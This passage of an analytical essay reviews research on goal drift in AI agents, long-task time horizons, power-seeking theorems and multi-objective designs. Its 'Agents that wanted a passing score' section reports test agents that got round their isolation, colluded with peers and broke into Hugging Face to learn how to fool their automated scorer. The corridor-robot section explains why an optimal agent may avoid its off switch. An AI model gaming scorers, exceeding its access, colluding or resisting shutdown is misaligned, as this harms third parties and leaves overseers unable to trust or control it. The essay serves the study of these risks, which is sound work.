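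A better argument that the results matter is that they bear on whether training tends to produce a strong general ability to get things done, attached to the wrong goal. If it does, failures should be consistent, because the AI will competently pursue the same wrong goal each time, as the game-playing network did when it ran to the right and ignored the coin. Scattered failures are some evidence that this isn't happening, but weak evidence when they come from exam questions, where a model has little chance to pursue anything other than an answer.

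### Fund managers under pressure

Goal drift studies address the question more directly by giving an agent a goal and testing whether it still pursues that goal after many steps. In Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), *Technical Report*, language models managed the portfolio of an imaginary investment firm. Some had instructions to maximise profits and others to minimise the emissions of the companies they invested in. The models then received emails in which clients and staff argued for the other goal but never ordered them to adopt it.

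The drift score compares how the same agent invests with and without this pressure. If it puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its score is 0.2. All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted to some extent. When the prompt only stated the goal, profit-maximisers scored between 0.51 and 0.93 and emission-minimisers between 0.25 and 0.37, so the agents gave up profit for the environment more readily than they gave up the environment for profit.

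A firmer prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal", reduced drift in every case, with the largest relative reduction in the two more capable models. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 words or word fragments in the hardest setting.

In another version, the agent had to pursue a different goal for a while as a step towards its main one, then switch back. The longer this temporary phase lasted, the more the agent drifted afterwards. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of a means becoming an end, as it did for the person who drove to the same shop so often that they became fond of the drive. But drift also increased as the agents became more likely to copy earlier patterns in the text, so the agents may just have continued what they had been doing.

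### Taking over from a weaker agent

Newer models keep to their goals much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, none showed more than minor drift over 30 steps of pressure.

In the next test, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal for 30 steps before a newer model took over its unfinished work. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both kept to the goal on their own, usually carried on in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, with a long temporary phase before the handover, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

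In that version, many of the other models invested new money in profitable shares but kept the environmental shares they had inherited, although their instructions covered the whole budget. They seemed to know the goal, so leaving half the fund where it was is not exactly a change of goals. Some of this may have been a misunderstanding, because GPT-5-mini performed perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings.

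The results also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues had models order patients in an imaginary emergency department, with instructions to put insured patients first and pressure to put the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini in this task, perhaps because the choices were simpler than in the investment experiment. Drift here meant treating people according to how ill they were, so agents that followed their instructions more consistently did not necessarily behave better.

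### When the code argues back

Agents also drift more easily in some directions than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a series of 12 tasks and one rule to follow throughout, which favoured one value over another. For example, the rule might require an agent to export user records with names attached, so that other programmers could use them, or to remove the names for privacy. In some runs, the code comments included arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's tips to claims that regulators had found a serious breach.

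GPT-5 mini never broke the rule requiring identifiable records without pressure to do so, but it broke the rule almost every time under pressure. It broke a rule that put speed ahead of security checks in none of the ten runs at the first task, but in all ten by the ninth. It almost never broke the opposite rules, which favoured privacy or security, even under pressure from the comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly in two of the three conflicts but almost never broke the rules about speed and security. Grok Code Fast 1 differed from both and sometimes gave up privacy for usefulness.

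Saebo and colleagues call all of these violations drift. But a programmer who found a notice about a regulator's complaint might also stop exporting people's names until someone had checked the notice. On this reading, GPT-5 mini's fairly consistent concern for privacy led it to follow its assigned rule inconsistently. The more firmly an agent holds values of its own, the less reliably it will follow instructions that conflict with them. We therefore can't tell from a drift score alone whether an agent is incoherent or has a settled preference for something else.

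The gradual rise in violations fits this reading less well. An agent with a settled preference should have objected to the first strong warning as much as to the ninth. But the comments accumulated during the work, which also gave the agent more reason to believe them.

### Able but not trying

An agent can also keep the right goal but not use its full abilities to pursue it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt and colleagues (2025), found this in most of the models it tested. Suppose a model can measure a plank accurately when measuring is its only task, because it takes ten readings and averages them. When asked to build the tallest possible shelf, it measures each plank only once and chooses the wrong ones. A low score for the shelf would suggest that the model can't measure accurately, but the separate test shows that it can.

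When models don't use their full abilities, it is harder to learn about their goals from performance alone. If two models build equally good shelves but one can measure more accurately, that one is making less use of what it can do, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more committed to a task.

### Longer and longer tasks

The strongest evidence that agents are becoming steadier comes from the research organisation METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then found the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

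Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

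To complete longer tasks, an agent has to make lasting mistakes less often. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and each step carries the same small chance of a mistake from which the agent never recovers. To finish half the time, the agent has to keep that chance to about 0.7 per cent. For a task of 1,000 steps, it has to be about 0.07 per cent. Forgetting the goal, or switching to another one, is a mistake of this kind. The agents must therefore have become much less likely to drift from the goal on these tasks, or much better at noticing when they have and returning to it.

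This is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found, because a model's failures can become rarer and more scattered at the same time, as with the larger model's guesses about the sweets. Whether an agent will reach the goal it was given depends more on how often it fails than on how similar its failures are.

The trend seems fairly secure, but the horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times, however, could change the horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for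 the AIs than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

It is less certain how far this steadiness extends beyond tasks with clear results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimated task length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a test, and the instructions are often incomplete.

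Models also do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models may still have pursued the goal consistently but been unable to judge what would make a test useful.

### One driver, many destinations

A taxi driver may get every passenger to the right address, despite roadworks and wrong turnings, without wanting to be at any of those places. Armstrong's test looks for similar outcomes from different starting points, so by that test the driver's goal is the station during one journey and the airport during the next. The driver might have one final goal, such as earning money, or several, including pride in the job and a liking for company, and we couldn't tell which from a list of completed journeys.

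Similarly, finishing a long programming task is good evidence that an AI can hold on to an assigned goal for a long time. It doesn't show whether the AI has one underlying goal, such as following instructions or getting a high score, or many learned work habits that a request triggers. Wentworth's planner with a replaceable target would also finish the task. None of these studies tests the argument that goals merge once a mind can rewrite itself, because none of the agents was given that ability.

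Changing the assignment partway through is a more informative test. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to ask for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, which suggests that they were taking the goal from the prompt at each step. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Qwen3-235B may have been continuing the behavior in its record rather than holding a fixed goal, since that would also explain why it adopted another agent's drift when it took over that agent's work. The version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched, so the standard version's persistence doesn't look like a deeply held goal either.

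Another approach is to give a model many unrelated assignments and see whether it keeps departing from them in the same direction. Saebo and colleagues took a small step towards this. In their experiments, GPT-5 mini gave up usefulness, convenience and speed in three different pieces of software, each time for privacy or security. That could come from one broad goal of protecting people, from two separate values, or from a habit of obeying security warnings. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because all three conflicts involved safety. Adding a conflict between readable code and fast code would help, because a goal of protecting people gives no reason to prefer either.

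## What mixed goals imply for power-seeking and for design

People who fear that an AI will seize power usually imagine it pursuing a single goal. If real systems have many goals, as animals do, this fear might be much less justified. Developers might also be able to make AI safer by giving it several limited goals. Both possibilities depend more on what an AI's goals are than on how many it has.

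### Values that hold each other in check

Heylighen argues that the standard worry about power-seeking, instrumental convergence, assumes a "unitary optimizer", whose one overriding goal determines all the means it adopts. An animal has several goals, and pursuing one to an extreme usually conflicts with another. An animal approaching food, for example, can flee at the sound of a cracking twig because fear takes over from hunger. A person who wants to be rich also wants to sleep, keep their friends and stay out of prison, so they seldom try everything that might make them rich.

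He thinks the human values that language models learn from text restrain them in a similar way, because a step has to seem plausible as well as lead to the goal. For example, taking over a power station might help with almost any task, but hardly anyone has written about it as a sensible step in an ordinary task such as planning a wedding.

But competing values hold back only the plans they conflict with. Suppose someone wants to paint, travel, support a sick brother and live somewhere quiet. These goals compete for the person's time and money, but none is a reason to turn down a pay rise, because more money would help with all of them. A mixture of goals therefore restrains the pursuit of power only if power, or the means of getting it, would harm at least one of those goals.

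### Shifting aims, people and states

TekhneMakre, a commenter on LessWrong, made a similar point in reply to nostalgebraist. A mind that keeps changing what it pursues, with no consistent outer goal, would still pursue most of the means that are useful for many different goals. On this view, people discuss agents with fixed goals because such agents are simpler to reason about, and the danger doesn't depend on the goal being fixed.

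The reply is convincing about means that are useful right away, but less so about power that takes years to build. An AI that wants to cure a disease on Monday and design a bridge on Tuesday can use more computers on both days. Someone who saves for a boat in January and spends the money on a party in February, however, won't get rich. An agent with shifting aims will accumulate power steadily only if it cares about whatever it will want later. Its uncertainty about those later aims then gives it an extra reason to keep its options open. TekhneMakre accepts part of this, adding that an agent's actions have to "add up" to have large consequences, so an agent that changes the world a great deal will look more like one with a utility function.

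People and states have mixed motives, and many of them seek power anyway. A government may want better schools, safer borders and another term in office, and tax revenue helps with all three. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state seeking power need not destroy all rival states, because it may also care at least a little about the people who live in them. They conclude that AIs might want power without wanting it enough to wipe out humanity.

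It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from a state's own values, because neighbours' armies also deter states, just as police deter people. Some states with mixed motives have conquered their neighbours when they could. The comparison therefore shows that mixed goals are compatible with seeking power, but it isn't good evidence that they would restrain an AI that nobody could stop.

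### A theorem about the off switch

Alex Turner, who later helped develop shard theory, worked on the best-known mathematical argument that agents tend to seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it as the average reward an agent in a given position could get by acting perfectly, taken across many possible reward functions.

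Suppose each place an agent could stay is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off can only stay off, so its average reward is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two rooms gets the larger of two random amounts, which averages 2/3. By this measure the second agent has more power, although nobody has specified either agent's goal.

A robot in a corridor illustrates why agents would tend to seek such positions. If it goes left, it switches off permanently. If it goes right, it can settle in a red room or a blue room. It maximizes average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. Being off is worth the most in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the robot does best by going right.

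Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this result. Under certain conditions, for any reward function, at least half of the ways to reassign its values among the states make it optimal to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three-quarters for a small example where the agent can settle in three places besides being off. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

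The theorem can still apply to a system with several goals. It requires the goal to be single and fixed, but not simple. The reward function could be a weighted sum of twenty goals, or even an arbitrary list of numbers, one for each state.

Some of the theorem's other assumptions fit mixed goals less well. The reward has to depend on the state of the world, so the theorem doesn't directly cover an agent whose motives depend on history that the state doesn't record. It also doesn't directly cover an agent that has no preference between some outcomes. It can cover hunger, because the state can include how hungry the agent is.

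The agent also has to follow the best possible plan for the whole future. The robot that learned to collect tennis balls doesn't do this, because it responds to whichever nearby thing attracts it most. If its off switch had played no part in its training, the robot would have no particular tendency to avoid the switch. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, even when it is better than any human's, but they expect their main conclusions to extend to it. Turner aims to extend the theory to learned behaviour in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

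The most doubtful step is from counting reward functions to predicting what an AI will do. The count gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose the robot in the corridor also cares about obeying orders, and obeying an order to switch off is worth 3 extra points. Being off is now worth at least 4 and neither room is worth more than 3, so the robot switches off whatever its other preferences are. Most rearrangements of its rewards would still lead it to choose a room, but that doesn't predict what this robot will do, because its rewards weren't chosen at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

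They also say they don't yet formally understand when a power-seeking agent will take power from others. The robot gains by keeping two rooms available, but nobody else loses anything.

### How much convergence is left

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be less predictable than Bostrom thinks. Part of his argument is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, likewise separates the claim that certain things would help with most goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue them.

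Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. We should therefore think Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of decisions.

The first is towards options that leave less to chance. The value of an option with many possible results is an average of their values, so the good and bad results partly cancel out. An option with one certain result is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad by Sia's standards, so it is more likely to rank first. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

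Sia's second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can choose prize A or prize B now, or first change its desires so that it will choose A. Two of these three options keep its present desires, so if each option is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, there is a two-thirds chance that it will keep them. This agrees with Bostrom, although Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

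The third is towards choices that allow more choices later. If someone offers Sia ten different prizes, one each day, and taking a prize ends the game, the first day's prize has a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite, so it will wait nine times out of ten.

This third bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow argues that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which will give it the same choice again if it lives. Playing allows more choices later, so a random Sia is more likely to play. The example is contrived, since staying alive normally gives an agent more choices, but it shows that this bias favours survival only when survival allows more choices.

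Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources, improving technology or becoming more intelligent, and stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't choose either.

The main difference from Turner and colleagues is what the agent can care about. The robot in the corridor cares only about where it ends up, but Sia might also care about what it does along the way. For example, it might prefer to keep calculating digits of pi rather than stop to turn people into computers. When these preferences are as strong and as random as its preferences about results, instrumentally useful actions lose most of their advantage.

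But an agent with random preferences about its own actions would be a poor product. It might refuse to open doors or send every email twice. Developers mostly reward results, so they have reason to expect systems that care more about results than Sia does, and resources would then be useful to those systems again. A person's goals are somewhere in between. Someone who wants a promotion and also dislikes lying cares about both the result and how they get it. The second goal gives them a reason to avoid some useful means, and this seems to be the main way that mixed goals weaken instrumental convergence. A second goal that is also about results, such as buying a bigger house, might strengthen it.

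### Agents that wanted a passing score

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release.

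The agents' apparent motive was surprisingly small. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of them had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, but they still tried to get a passing score and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They were particularly worried that it would check how they had reached their answers, though METR believes OpenAI had never set up that check.

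In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer. Other reasons they gave were to find solutions to particular tasks and to gain resources that the group could share.

To pass the test, the agents needed to fool the scorer, and to do that they needed to know more about it. They thought another company's computers might hold that information. Unauthorised access to those computers is a form of power, and the agents sought it without any apparent ambition beyond the test. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. It doesn't show that the agents would have tried to take control of anything larger.

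The agents also had more than one motive. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This is weaker evidence of selflessness than it sounds, since some believed they had already lost their chance of a valid score. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help after losing that chance.

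This is a problem for Heylighen's argument. The agents evidently had some idea of what was ethical, but it didn't restrain their other motives. Helpfulness, which people usually want in an AI, seems to have led more agents to join. Choosing plausible steps wasn't much protection either. In a test about breaking into software, with hundreds of other agents already taking part, joining them may have seemed the natural next step.

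Heylighen could fairly reply that the goal of passing came from the task and that nothing suggests the agents secretly wished to dominate people. Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. The incident is therefore good evidence that an AI can do serious harm without a secret grand goal, though it gives little support to the fear of an AI that has one.

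METR inferred these motives largely from the agents' messages and written reasoning, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The agents it studied might have learned to want high scores for their own sake, or just to keep trying when a task seemed impossible.

### Giving an AI enough

Heylighen retells the legend of King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches will turn to gold and then can't eat because his food turns to gold too. A designer could avoid this mistake by keeping food and gold as separate objectives and specifying how much of each is enough.

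Set points would do this. Objectives without an upper limit can instead have diminishing returns, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. *Why modelling multi objective homeostasis is essential* applies the same idea to instrumental goals. For example, an AI that builds walls to protect something should treat wall-building as one useful activity among several and stop when its effort would be better spent elsewhere.

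*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could follow objectives like these over many steps. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models now well behind the best. Each test gave the model a description of the rules and, at every step, the current levels, its past actions and a separate reward for each objective. The model then replied with one or two numbers. Each model did ten runs of each test, with 100 steps per run.

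In one test, the model had to keep a quantity near a target. At every step the quantity changed at random by between −5 and +3, so it fell by 1 on average, and the model could add to it. The model earned one point for each unit it added. If the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of the difference. For example, when the quantity is 15 above the target, adding 5 earns 5 points but raises the penalty from 150 to 200, so the model should add nothing and wait for the quantity to fall. Another test had two such quantities, which changed independently.

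A third test had two objectives with diminishing returns. The model could distribute up to ten units between them at each step, and their totals started at 110 and 120. At first, ten units were worth about 8.7 points for the first objective and 8.0 for the second. If the model put everything into the first for 100 steps, that objective's total would reach 1,110, and another ten units there would be worth only 0.9 points, while ten units for the second would still be worth 8.0. The model was also penalized for letting the totals grow too far apart.

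The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, and in some runs they succeeded throughout. In others they began to ignore a target, neglect one objective or maximise the other, sometimes adding larger and larger amounts. They could wait and do nothing when they had one quantity to control, but had trouble doing so with two, even though each could be handled separately. Their context windows were far from full, so they hadn't simply run out of memory.

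A fourth test, harvesting a resource that grew back, produced a different failure, which a tendency to maximise can't explain. GPT-4o mini started well by letting the resource reach its maximum, but then harvested too little and often fell into a repetitive pattern.

A later abstract of *BioBlue* suggests that the models increasingly copied the pattern of their recent actions and lost track of the instructions. A model that had added 3, 4 and 5 units might add 6 next because that continued the sequence. If this is right, the models behaved much like maximisers without having acquired a new goal of maximising anything. The abstract doesn't explain why the runaway behaviour appeared only when there were several objectives.

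We can't infer much from these results about how today's best models would do. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also identified many of the failures by reading the records, so it is hard to say exactly how common they were. The tests are still a useful warning, because the tasks were very easy. A few lines of ordinary code could keep both quantities near their targets by adding only what was missing. Describing balanced objectives to a model is evidently not enough to make it balance them, although training it to do so might work better.

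### Balance under pressure

An AI that balances its objectives perfectly could still be dangerous, because a fixed target doesn't limit how much the AI will do to make sure of meeting it. This is why Bostrom's agent kept checking whether it had made exactly 32 paperclips. Similarly, an AI whose only job is to keep a greenhouse between 18 and 22 degrees gains nothing by heating it to 40, but a spare generator might still cut its chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

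Diminishing returns would help only if the greenhouse needed the money for something else. An AI with plenty of resources might satisfy all its other objectives and have only security left to spend the rest on. Its designers would have to penalize spending itself, or design the AI to treat a 99 per cent chance as good enough.

Balancing objectives can also produce bad results when an AI is short of something important. A care robot might add up the squares of its shortages, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. If its battery is 20 units low and the patient's room is 2 degrees too cold, its total is 400 + 4 = 404. If turning the heating down by one degree saves one unit of battery, the robot gets the lowest total, 121 + 121 = 242, when the battery is 11 units low and the room is 11 degrees too cold. The robot has followed the formula correctly but left the patient in a freezing room. Its designers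 could prevent this by setting an absolute minimum for the room's temperature, but they would have to think of every such limit in advance.

Heylighen sees a strength in the way a previously overruled value can suddenly become dominant when circumstances change. This helps an animal react to a sound that might be a predator. But it also means that the values that normally restrain an AI could lose their influence in an emergency, when people would most want them to work.

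Giving each objective to a separate agent doesn't remove the problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents in which one agent puts its own role ahead of the overall task. For example, an agent that checks answers may reject ones that are already good enough. A single agent can make a similar mistake when it keeps searching for information it has already found.

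Mixed goals are also harder to inspect. If an AI had one fixed goal, a researcher who found it would know a great deal about what the AI might do. If it has ten motives that can each be active or inactive, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and with twenty there are more than a million. Most of these may never occur, but testers don't know which ones will. They also need to know how strong each motive is compared with the others, and asking the AI about ethics may not reveal this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might well have said that such an attack was unethical if testers had asked them.

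Keeping objectives separate makes it easier to see when a model neglects one of them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave each model a separate score for each objective, so they could tell which one it was neglecting. A single total could have stayed high while one objective collapsed. But the scores don't show what the model itself was pursuing, which might have been both objectives, one of them, or just the next number in a sequence.
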